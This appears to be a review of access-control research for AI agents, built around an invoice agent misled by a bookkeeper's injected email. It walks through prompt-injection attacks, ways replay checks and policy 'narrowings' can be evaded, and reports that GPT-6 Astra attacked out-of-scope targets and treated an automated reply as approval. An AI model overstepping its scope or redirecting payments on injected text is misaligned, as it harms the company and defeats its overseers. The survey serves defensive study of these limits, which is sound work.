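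| Outputs compared | Average character match |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 with itself | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 16.9% |
| Different models | 11.4% |

Replay works well for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kimi K2.5's outputs resemble one another across runs only slightly more than different models' outputs do. At the best threshold Zhou found for this measure, 14.6%, the rates of rejecting the right model and accepting the wrong one add up to about 43 percentage points, so an auditor would need many comparisons. The size of the experiment is also unclear, because ten repetitions of 100 prompts on nine models would make 9,000 calls, but the paper reports 5,400.

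Zhou calculates how much a series of successful replays can prove. If a substitute model passes n independent checks, then with 99% confidence the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most:

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

This comes to about 9% for 50 checks and 2.3% for 200. At 9%, a company with 1,000 invoices a month could still have about 90 on which the substitute behaved differently, and the bookkeeper needs only one. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are typical of the agent's real work, so a model that misbehaves only when Harlow Print's name appears could easily pass.

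In a separate test, Zhou trained three small open models to misbehave on certain inputs, and replay detected at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration. But the altered models' outputs matched the originals' by only 5.7% on average, less than the outputs of different models matched each other in the first experiment. Zhou acknowledges that subtler alterations may be harder to detect.

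A small change to an output could also leave it above the threshold. Suppose the agent's payment request is 1,000 characters long and an attacker replaces all eight digits of the account number. The altered request would still match the original by at least 99.2%, above the 98% threshold that Zhou suggests for agents that write code. Requiring an exact match would catch the change, but only a highly reproducible model could meet that requirement.

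Replay wouldn't catch the bookkeeper's original fraud, even with exact matching, because the declared model did read his email and request the payment. Running it again on the same email would probably produce the same request. Zhou says the ledger can help investigators trace such injections afterwards, but doesn't claim that it prevents them.

### Tools that arrive later, and tools that combine

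An MCP server can add tools while an agent is running. Under Zhou's rule, adding even a harmless currency converter would stop the invoice agent from paying anything until somebody approved the new tool. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes less than a tenth of a millisecond of computing time. But if a person reviewed every change, a company with 100 such agents would need 52,000 reviews a year.

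To reduce the load, Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and entries that cover a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. Both weaken the check, since a malicious update could fall within the approved range. A more cautious arrangement would let the agent keep using its approved tools and block the new one until review. The verifier could then automatically approve minor updates to read-only tools, if the company had tested for itself that they were read-only, and have a person review anything that can pay, edit or send messages.

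Even a complete and current manifest may not reveal what an agent can do. "Looks up suppliers" and "sends email" are ordinary entries, but an agent with both tools can send every supplier's bank details to a stranger. A manifest of ten tools has ten entries, but those tools can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Some single entries are just as uninformative. Zhou notes that a manifest can correctly record that an agent may run code without showing what code it will run.

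Splitting the tools between agents doesn't necessarily prevent a leak. Zhou's design ensures that agents working together can access only what their separate certificates allow, so two agents that lack access to payroll can't combine their certificates to get it. But if one agent can read supplier records and another can send email, the first can message the bank details to the second, which can email them out, without either agent exceeding its permissions. Zhou's framework leaves this kind of data flow to other tools. The company could prevent the leak by having the email system reject any message that contains a supplier's account number, or by letting the agent that reads the records send messages only to the payment system.

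## Theory and prototypes: what a declared purpose can establish

If the invoice agent emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the finance manager would object even if the agent's manifest listed every tool it used, because paying an invoice never requires sending that email. The declared purpose gives her a standard for judging what the agent does. To apply the same standard, a computer has to determine which purpose a particular request serves.

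### Three purposes behind one request

The manager assigns the agent the purpose of paying approved supplier invoices under £5,000. The agent may also state a purpose with each request, such as "to pay invoice 831" when it asks for Harlow Print's bank details. The stated purpose may differ from the assigned one, and the aim the agent's behaviour actually serves may differ from both.

| What happens | Assigned purpose | Stated purpose | Aim the behaviour serves |
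|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays Harlow Print | Pay invoices | Pay invoice 831 | Pay invoice 831 |
| A sales colleague asks the agent for a supplier list, and it makes one | Pay invoices | Compile a supplier list | Compile a supplier list |
| The agent looks up an account to pay a bill but gives the wrong reason | Pay invoices | Audit | Pay a bill |
| The bookkeeper's email misleads the agent | Pay invoices | Pay an invoice | Put £4,200 in the bookkeeper's account |

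The records system can easily refuse the request for the supplier list, because the agent states a purpose outside its job. It might also refuse the request that gives the wrong reason, even though the agent is only trying to pay a bill. In the bookkeeper's fraud, the stated purpose matches the assigned one, so nothing looks wrong. A misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its owner never intended, could state the same purpose to gain access. The records system could not tell from that statement whether the agent was deceived, misaligned or working properly.

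### Purpose-based access control

In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) attach purposes to data. An organisation first arranges its purposes in a tree, with the most general at the top. The company's tree might look like this.

```
Any purpose
  Payments
    Pay invoice
    Refund customer
  Marketing
    Email offers
    Phone offers
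```

Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, P. Allowing a purpose also allows everything beneath it in the tree, and A↓ stands for the resulting set. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything beneath it and everything above it, which gives the set P↕. A request with purpose p complies if:

p ∈ A↓ and p ∉ P↕

Suppose the company allows "Payments" for supplier bank details but prohibits "Refund customer", since refunds have nothing to do with suppliers.

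| Stated purpose | In A↓? | In P↕? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice | Yes | No | Accept |
| Refund customer | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Payments | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Email offers | No | No | Refuse |

The system refuses "Payments" because that purpose includes refunds, so the agent has to state the narrower purpose, "Pay invoice". The company can set these labels for all supplier records at once and choose whether a label on an individual record may override them.

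The weak point in Byun and colleagues' method is that users state their own purpose with each request. The system checks that a user's role entitles them to claim that purpose, but not that the claim is true. An administrator can add conditions, such as office hours. If the company authorises the invoice agent for "Pay invoice" between 9 am and 5 pm, the agent can still read the bank details of 400 suppliers in one morning by giving that purpose 400 times.

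### Purpose as part of a plan

To test such a claim, an auditor needs to know what it means for an action to be "for" a purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if the actor chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible.

They express this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions one step at a time when the results are uncertain. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability of each result, and a score, r, for how much each action advances the purpose. Later scores count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The best plan has the highest expected value of:

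r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Tschantz and colleagues also exclude plans with redundant steps, which add nothing to the result.

In one example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. After taking an X-ray, he has a 90% chance of being able to make a diagnosis immediately. Otherwise he has to send the patient's record to his practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while sending a clear X-ray to the practice first reduces the value to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. A physician planning only for treatment would therefore never send a clear X-ray. He would send an unclear one, and his purpose would be treatment even if the test failed.

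Tschantz and colleagues surveyed paid online participants to find out whether people use the word "purpose" this way. Participants judged whether a case worker had obeyed a hospital policy that let staff share medical records with outside specialists only for treatment. The researchers excluded 20 people who got too many factual questions wrong, which left 187.

| The case worker's plan | Did the treatment succeed? | Said the worker obeyed | Said the worker did not |
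|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% | 4% |
| Cut costs | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cut costs | No | 17% | 79% |

Most participants judged the worker by the plan rather than the outcome, which supports the definition. But the scenarios described the plan explicitly, whereas an auditor usually has only a log of actions. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that describing the plan may have led participants to think in terms of plans.

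When the physician sends an unclear X-ray to his practice, he takes the best step towards a diagnosis and also earns a fee. The log entry would be the same whether he wanted to treat the patient or make money. An auditor can prove a violation only if no plan for the permitted purpose would have produced the logged actions. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive. A longer record can help, because in this model a physician interested only in profit would send the clear X-rays too, but it could not expose one who sent only the unclear ones.

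The same is true when the invoice agent reads Harlow Print's bank details. An agent about to pay Harlow Print needs them, and so does an agent collecting every supplier's details for an outsider. If it next reads the details of a supplier with no outstanding bill, its actions no longer fit a plan to pay invoices, but by then it has both suppliers' details.

This kind of audit is also demanding. The auditor has to model everything the agent could have done, and the researchers' program took up to 70 minutes to check a model with 16,250 states on a laptop of the time. Tschantz and colleagues concede that people rarely plan as well as the model requires. Language models also take unnecessary steps, so an agent that read the same record twice could fail the audit even if it was only trying to pay a bill. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz et al., 2013) extends the definition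 to cover how someone uses information as well as which actions they take.

### Vague, narrow and false purposes

Purpose is still useful to a reviewer who can't tell what an agent intends, because the reviewer can check whether the agent uses more than that purpose requires. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses purpose in this way. Article 5, which *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) reproduces for a test of illegal behaviour by agents, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. For example, an agent needs a sole trader's account number to pay her invoice, but not to count the invoices she has sent.

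Telling an agent its purpose may also improve its behaviour. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to decide which people in a company's database were eligible for marketing. When its instructions specified the purpose, it wrote 108 passages over 30 runs rejecting loose readings of the data, such as counting people with a blank consent field as eligible. In one run it excluded three people whose records showed consent but no date, which was stricter than its instructions required. The paper treats these passages as evidence of what the agent did rather than why, because a model's explanation may not reflect the process behind its action. The same caution applies to an agent's stated reason for reading a bank record.

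How much a declared purpose helps depends on its wording. "Support the finance team" could cover reading payroll. "Pay invoices" is clearer, but read strictly, it would stop the agent from cancelling a duplicate payment. If staff have to approve an exception every day, they will probably ask for a broader purpose, and the company may end up with one as vague as the first.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on law and agentic AI, discusses the UK Information Commissioner's Office's concern that an agent's purposes may be "too wide". It argues that an agent's system prompt and tools set its real limits, so if the agent reads too much, the developer has failed to restrict its access. The argument is mostly right about what can stop an agent, although a prompt is a weak limit if the model may disobey it. The developer still needs a description of the job to decide which tools to provide, and a vague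 description makes it hard to say that any tool is unnecessary.

A company can reduce its reliance on an agent's own statements by fixing the purpose of each tool in advance. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a policy ties each tool to a declared purpose and lists the kinds of data that purpose requires. A shopping agent handling a refund may use a customer's email address and order number, but a monitor treats collecting her date of birth as a violation. The monitor also checks for "purpose laundering", where the agent uses data for a purpose the policy never declared. The agent can't avoid these limits by giving a different reason, unless the same tool serves several purposes and the monitor must infer which one applies.

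### Agentic JWT

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) puts the purpose into the agent's credential. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for OAuth tokens. The company first registers each agent and the approved workflows (sequences of steps) with its identity provider. A small library runs alongside the agent and tracks the steps. Whenever the agent calls an outside service, the library requests an "intent token" from the identity provider.

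Besides the usual fields for audience, scope and expiry, an intent token for a payment to Harlow Print might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Pay supplier invoice |
| Step | Send payment |
| Initiated by | invoice-agent-0417 |
| Executed by | payment-agent-0932 |
| Delegation chain | invoice-agent-0417, payment-agent-0932 |
| Execution context | Invoice 831 |
| Agent checksum | A hash of the executing agent's prompt template, tools and configuration |

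The identity provider issues the token only if the checksum matches the registered one, the step fits the approved workflow, and the delegation chain is valid. If an email led the agent to skip the approval check and pay immediately, the agent couldn't get a token for the payment.

The bookkeeper's fraud follows the approved steps and changes only the account number, so it could still succeed unless the execution context included the account on file and the payment system checked the new number against it. "Intent" in this design means a workflow the company registered earlier, which may differ from what the manager wants today.

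Goswami's prototype has four agents that find and patch vulnerable software packages, and only one of them needs permission to change code. Goswami lists twelve threats and describes running the same attacks first with ordinary tokens, then with intent tokens. He reports that the prototype blocked every threatening request, including those that used stolen tokens, impersonated another agent or exceeded an agent's scope. He also reports that detecting impersonation added less than 2 milliseconds.

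The paper doesn't report the number of attempts or the results for individual threats, and it leaves the full security and performance evaluation to a later publication. The largest gap concerns prompt injection. The agent's full prompt changes with every invoice, so the system has to distinguish ordinary invoice text from an injected instruction, and Goswami writes that this is "yet to be tested" across a range of real situations. He has a pending patent application on the design. The results justify testing the design further, but not yet relying on it for payments.

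### Limits drawn from the task

An alternative is to derive the agent's permissions from each task. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines task-based access control this way. For a task t, the agent receives:

Π(t) = {(s, x) : t needs tool s, and needs to perform action x with it}

The permissions begin and end with the task. For "pay invoice 831", they would let the agent read invoices, read supplier records and send payments. But the definition doesn't specify which supplier the agent may pay, or how much.

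Zhu and Wang (2026), who work at the software firm Accentrust, add such details in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. They distinguish the user's request, the system's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that existing policy permits. A gateway records the result in a short-lived certificate, hides tools the task doesn't need, and checks each action before it happens. For example, if a user asks for an entry of 23.50, the gateway should reject one of 2,350.

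The gateway derives the certificate only from the user's authenticated message, so an attached invoice or a supplier's email can't add anything to it. For a compound task, such as finding duplicate records and deleting the one the user picks, it first issues a certificate for the search, and issues another for the deletion only after the user has picked a record.

A certificate, like a manifest used only as a restriction, can't add to what the company has granted, but a mistaken certificate can allow more than the user asked for. In 306 trials with language models, Zhu and Wang's full system completed no unsafe actions, but it still accepted unsafe requests as drafts at rates of about 9% to 27%. None of the drafts took effect, though someone could cause harm by approving one without reading it closely. A further check eliminated these drafts but also blocked a lot of useful work. Zhu and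 Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting the certificate right.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, have each service work out for itself what the task permits. They point out that a $500 spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to spend $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. In their system, PAuth, the user submits a task in ordinary language, and a language model at each service translates it into code once, before the agent acts. Ordinary software then turns the code into exact rules. For "pay Harlow Print's invoice 831 to the account on file", the payment system's rule might be:

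```
send_payment(
  account = supplier_record("Harlow Print").account,
  amount  = invoice(831).amount)
```

Each service also signs the values it returns and records where they came from. The payment system accepts an account number only if the records system has signed it as Harlow Print's. Even if the bookkeeper's email convinced the agent, the payment would fail because the records system hasn't signed the account number in the email. But if he had already persuaded the clerk to change the record, the records system would sign his number.

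Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. These calls changed an amount or a recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634. It authorised all 100 tasks when the researchers had worded them fully, but only 71 as originally worded. The other 29 left out details or referred the agent to another document, so PAuth had to prompt the user. The instruction "Deal with the invoices in my inbox" would cause the same problem. For the invoice agent, the approval system could submit a precise task for each approved invoice, so the manager would not have to write them.

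These are good results for precise tasks. But the researchers designed the attacks themselves, and they assume that the user has reviewed an unambiguous task and that each service's model translates it correctly. A translation error would usually block a legitimate action, because PAuth refuses anything its rules don't permit. PAuth also sends the full task to every service involved, so if the task mentions a dispute with a supplier, the bank could see it.

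### Where the checks have to be

A precise limit works only if whatever enforces it has access to the relevant facts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The task allows the assistant only to read that week's calendar, but text in an invitation leads it to try to send an email.

| Where the check runs | What it can do | What it can miss |
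|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Block the proposed email | That the recipient came from the invitation, unless another program supplies this history |
| In the email tool | Block recipients outside the company | Whether the user asked for this email |
| In the software coordinating the task | Trace the email back to the invitation | A call that bypasses the coordinating software |
| At the email service | Refuse a call even if it bypassed the other checks | The email's origin, unless another program supplies it |

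The company therefore needs one check in the coordinating software, which has access to the whole task, and another at the service that performs the action.

Knowing the task also helps identify harmful combinations of tools. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares actions with a profile of the task, and its 20 test scenarios include sequences that are unsafe only as a whole, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something over the network. The profile is useful here because many tasks need one of these actions but not both.

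The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that completing a task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its authority. The invoice agent could pay Harlow Print the right amount and also keep a copy of the company's bank details. *Purpose IR* (2026) therefore uses the user's purpose to limit what an agent may store for later use, separately from what it may read. After paying invoice 831, the agent could keep a record of the payment but not the account number, so someone who tricked the agent with an email the following week couldn't get the number from its memory.

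## Controlled experiments: what happens when an agent's authority is limited

An agent can finish its task and still exceed its authority, so an experiment on limits has to measure both, and it has to keep the agent the same while the limit changes. The company would run invoice-agent-0417 many times with the same model, prompt and inbox, including the bookkeeper's email. In half the runs the agent could pay any account, and in the other half only accounts on file. If it sent fewer fraudulent payments in the second half, the permission caused the drop, because the agent's name, token and owner never changed.

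The experimenter could instead change what the agent can read, or what it is told about its limits. These are different tests, because a permission can stop a harmful request after the model has produced it, while an instruction works only if the model follows it. In every case the experimenter should also count the invoices that the agent pays correctly, since an agent with no permissions would resist every attack but pay no invoices.

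### AgentDojo

Researchers often run such experiments on *AgentDojo* (2024), a test set for prompt injection. The agent works in a simulated bank, office, travel service or Slack workspace. A user gives it a harmless task, such as summarising unread emails, and an attacker has placed instructions in an email or file that the agent will read.

AgentDojo began with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user task and attack. After each run, ordinary software checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether money moved or an email went out, so the score doesn't depend on another language model to judge the outcome.

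### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker holds a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and the details of each call. Part of a policy for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
allow read_supplier when name == "Harlow Print"
allow send_payment when amount < 5000
```

The checker blocks any call that no rule allows. It contains no language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result, however persuasive an email is. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try another way to finish the job.

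A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, for example which Slack account belongs to the user. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can hold, makes this comparison. Progent applies narrowings automatically. It treats any other change as an expansion and sends it to an approver, either a person or a fixed rule.

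Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Limit on the agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| A policy from the user's request, with no later changes | 2.5% |
| A policy that changes, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A policy that changes, with a person reviewing the first version and every expansion | 0% |

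The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read. On ASB, a second test set with ten scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

On AgentDojo, attacks fell by 38.9 percentage points, and the policy derived from the user's request accounts for 37.4 of those points (about 96%). This is good evidence for setting an agent's limits before it opens its inbox, based on a trusted statement of its task, as Zhu and Wang's certificates do.

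One of the rival defences removed unneeded tools but ignored the details of each call, and it stopped fewer attacks and lost more useful work. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports the same weakness in the common agent frameworks it audited. By default, they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call, which leaves room for a confused deputy.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a malicious tool result could loosen those policies during an update. The approval step addresses the second objection only if the approver refuses bad expansions. The 1.0% result comes from a setting that approved every expansion, so it doesn't show that the approval step works. Automatically refusing every expansion did slightly better against attacks.

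The comparison of policies can also miss a harmful change. Suppose the first policy lets the agent pay any account up to its limit. The agent reads the bookkeeper's email, and the misled policy writer proposes a rule that allows only a payment of £4,200 to the bookkeeper's account. The new policy permits fewer calls, so it counts as a narrowing and takes effect without approval. The old policy would also have allowed the payment. Progent guarantees that the set of permitted calls won't grow without approval, which is useful only if the first policy was already close to what the manager wanted. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs.

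### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), restricts how information can affect the agent's plan. According to Shi and colleagues, it uses the user's trusted request to work out the steps of a task and how data moves between them. Text that the agent reads later can't change those steps. If the plan for invoice 831 takes the account number from the supplier record, the bookkeeper's email can't add a step that takes the number from somewhere else.

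Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL reduces how much useful work an agent completes and requires changes to the agent's internal design. They are comparing it with their own system, which needs no such changes, but one of their examples shows why a plan made in advance can restrict an agent. A user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email lists for the week. The agent can't know which steps the task requires until it reads the email, but CaMeL prevents text like that email from changing the plan.

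### AgentBound

Progent checks what an agent asks a tool to do, but the tool is also a program and may do things the agent didn't ask for. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with all the rights of the agent's software. A server that looks up places on a map could therefore read private files, and a check on the agent's calls might not detect it.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives each server a manifest of the files, network addresses and secrets it needs. A program called AgentBox runs the server and blocks its access to anything else. The idea comes from Android, where an app has to declare which parts of the phone it uses. Unlike an A2A Agent Card, the manifest limits what the server can access, and other software enforces that limit.

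The researchers ran several malicious servers, using different kinds of attack, with and without AgentBox. AgentBox blocked most of the threats and added an average of 0.6 milliseconds of delay. In one kind of attack, a server behaves well at first and later adds harmful instructions to its tool description. The server keeps the same name, as in Zhou's capability-identity gap, but the limits on its files and network connections also stay the same.

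Bühler and colleagues also tested whether software could write the manifests. They collected the 296 most popular MCP servers, generated manifests from source code, and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct as written and confirmed that the permission categories covered everything their servers needed.

So about one manifest in five needed a correction. A missing permission stops the server from working, which its developer would probably notice, but an unnecessary permission causes no visible trouble. The developers may therefore have missed some permissions that were too broad. Generating a manifest from a malicious server's code is also risky, because the software could list the malicious access as one of the server's needs. Somebody independent of the developer still has to review the list.

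A correct manifest, like a narrow token, doesn't prevent misuse of the access it allows, such as a payment server's connection to the bank. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which they call the "semantic gap".

### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permissions that services already offer. Gmail, for instance, groups its operations into OAuth scopes, and some broader scopes contain narrower ones. MiniScope gives each scope a weight, then uses integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, to select the set with the lowest total weight that covers every operation in the agent's plan. The user approves those scopes once or permanently, as with app permissions on a phone, and MiniScope blocks calls outside them.

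The experiment compared this solver with language models told to choose the fewest permissions. The researchers had a language model invent requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Leading commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the solver's choice in 70% to 83% of cases, while the two open models did so in 20% to 34%. The commercial models usually chose enough permissions to do the job, but often chose too many.

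On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's. The choices of Qwen 3, an open model, allowed 2.19 times as many, so an agent that needed 30 operations would have access to about 66. These ratios don't account for how much harm each operation could do, so an unnecessary right to delete email counts the same as one to list folders.

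These results are a reason for caution about Progent, in which a language model writes the policy. Progent did well on AgentDojo's simulated applications, but Zhu and colleagues point out that real applications have many more operations and more complicated permissions. The models they tested made more mistakes as permissions and plans became more complicated.

The right answer may also depend on how the researchers define it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether the smallest set of permissions is unique. Suppose the invoice agent could do its job with either of two sets of permissions, neither of which includes the other. MiniScope's cost formula would select one, and a language model that chose the other could be marked wrong even though a security team might prefer the model's choice.

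Zhu and colleagues then applied their solver to connectors, the links that let ChatGPT and Claude use other services. Six connectors requested more access than their advertised tools needed.

| Connector | Operations the requested permissions allow | Operations the smallest sufficient permissions allow |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
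| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors only let users read emails and events, but their permissions also covered changing and deleting them. A user who judged the connectors' authority by their tool lists would have underestimated it. The paper reporting this appeared in December 2025, and the companies may have changed these permissions since.

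MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took, but the larger burden was on the user's attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated user with security-aware instructions confirmed about a quarter as often as when every operation needed its own approval. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show how soon a busy manager would start choosing "Always allow".

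That choice leaves the permission in place after the task ends. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, because a system can authorise each action correctly and still let an agent keep privileges it no longer needs.

Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many attacks succeeded. They guarantee that the agent can't make a call outside the scopes the user has approved, but it can still misuse an approved scope. For example, a user who lets an agent send one Slack message usually gives it permission to message anyone in the workspace.

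### What agents do with surplus authority

Experiments suggest that agents use permissions they don't need, so spare permissions add risk even when nobody attacks the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The invoice agent would do the same if it opened Harlow Print's record with an editing tool just to read the account number.

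Such tests work best when one tool is clearly more powerful than the other. ToolPrivBench ranks privileges on five levels, and according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the benchmark's reviewers discard cases where the difference is ambiguous. This makes the scores easier to trust but excludes some of the hardest choices. If one tool can read every supplier's record and another can edit only Harlow Print's, the safer choice depends on whether the company is more worried about leaks or unwanted changes. High rates of over-privileged choices in the clear cases are still a good reason to remove permissions an agent doesn't need instead of trusting it not to use them.

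### When the limit is only an instruction

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what happens when a model has been told its scope but can go beyond it. On 28 September 2026, it published results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it had examined before release. The tests ran entirely in simulation, and AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for the older GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

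The rewording matters because an agent might exceed a vague scope by misunderstanding it. For example, OpenAI later pointed out that nobody had explicitly told the agents in AISI's live-internet runs of July 2026 how they could use their internet access. If the instructions list the permitted targets, a misunderstanding is less likely to be the reason an agent goes beyond them.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The invoice agent could likewise treat an out-of-office message from the finance manager as approval. A request for approval protects the company only if the payment system waits for a genuine answer, and the agent shouldn't decide whether an answer is genuine.

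The percentages don't show how often Astra would exceed its scope in ordinary use. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. Completing an attack also takes skill, so GPT-5.5's score of zero may partly reflect weaker abilities rather than better obedience.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that in its own alignment tests Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted the independent findings, although the system card described them. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model may break rules less often across many tests but more often in one kind of situation. The disagreement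 makes it hard to rank the two models, but both went outside their written scope in some of AISI's runs, so a written scope alone was not enough to constrain either.

AISI's published results compare models and instructions, so they don't show how much a technical barrier would have helped. The institute says sandboxing (confining a program to an isolated environment) and monitoring may be needed, but that both could become less reliable as models improve.

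### Adaptive attackers, newer models and untested names

AgentDojo describes the attacks in its original tests as "relatively simple". In a fixed test, the attacker's text stays the same whatever defence the agent has. A real attacker who knew the invoice agent's policy would stop asking for forbidden actions and look for a harmful one that the policy allowed. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack aimed at users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced attack success substantially. But they designed both the attack and the defence, as Zhou and Goswami did in their tests.

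Even a low success rate can be too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent, since an email that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can easily vary the wording. Small test sets add to the uncertainty. If a defence stopped all 629 of AgentDojo's original attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, with 99% confidence, according to the formula Zhou used for replays. That bound would apply only to attacks of the same kind.

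The measured benefit of a defence also depends on the model. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time, and Progent cut this by 38.9 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, which is a proportional reduction of about 93% but a drop of only 6.3 percentage points. Models have changed since these experiments. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a successor to GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. That test measured hacking ability rather than respect for scope, but it is a reason not to assume that barriers which held against GPT-4o will hold against current models.

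Shi and colleagues reduced attacks on ASB to zero with hand-written rules, but they knew which tools in the test were malicious. A company lacks that advantage. The finance manager, for example, would have to write her rules before knowing which supplier's bookkeeper was dishonest.

The evidence so far also makes it difficult to choose between these systems, because Progent's main results are about attacks and MiniScope's are about permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks. A useful trial of the invoice agent would report fraudulent payments, genuine invoices left unpaid and the hours of the manager's time used.

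These studies test limits on authority, but seldom test permanent identifiers or ownership. Progent would have blocked the same calls if the agent had received a new name before every run. To test identifiers, researchers could give two groups of simulated companies the same misbehaving agents, let operators in only one group register a suspended agent under a new name, and compare how much money each group lost before it stopped the agents for good. To test ownership, they could list a current employee as the owner of some agents and a former employee as the owner of others, and measure how long somebody took to respond to an alarm.

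## Observation and consultation: what agents in use declare and what organisations report

Experiments show what effect a limit on an agent can have, but not how many companies have set one. To find that out, researchers can inspect agents already in use or ask the organisations that run them. Governments have also asked specialists how organisations should handle agents. The answers are expert judgement, and much of the advice concerns problems that nobody involved has counted.

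### Comparing permissions with use

Zhu and colleagues inspected six connectors in use with ChatGPT and Claude. Together, the connectors requested permissions for 215 operations, but their advertised tools needed only 131. About 39% of the requested access was therefore surplus.

The ChatGPT and Claude connectors for Notion, a note-taking service, requested equally broad access, although ChatGPT's needed less than half as much as Claude's. Notion already offered narrower permissions, so whoever set up ChatGPT's connector could have requested less.

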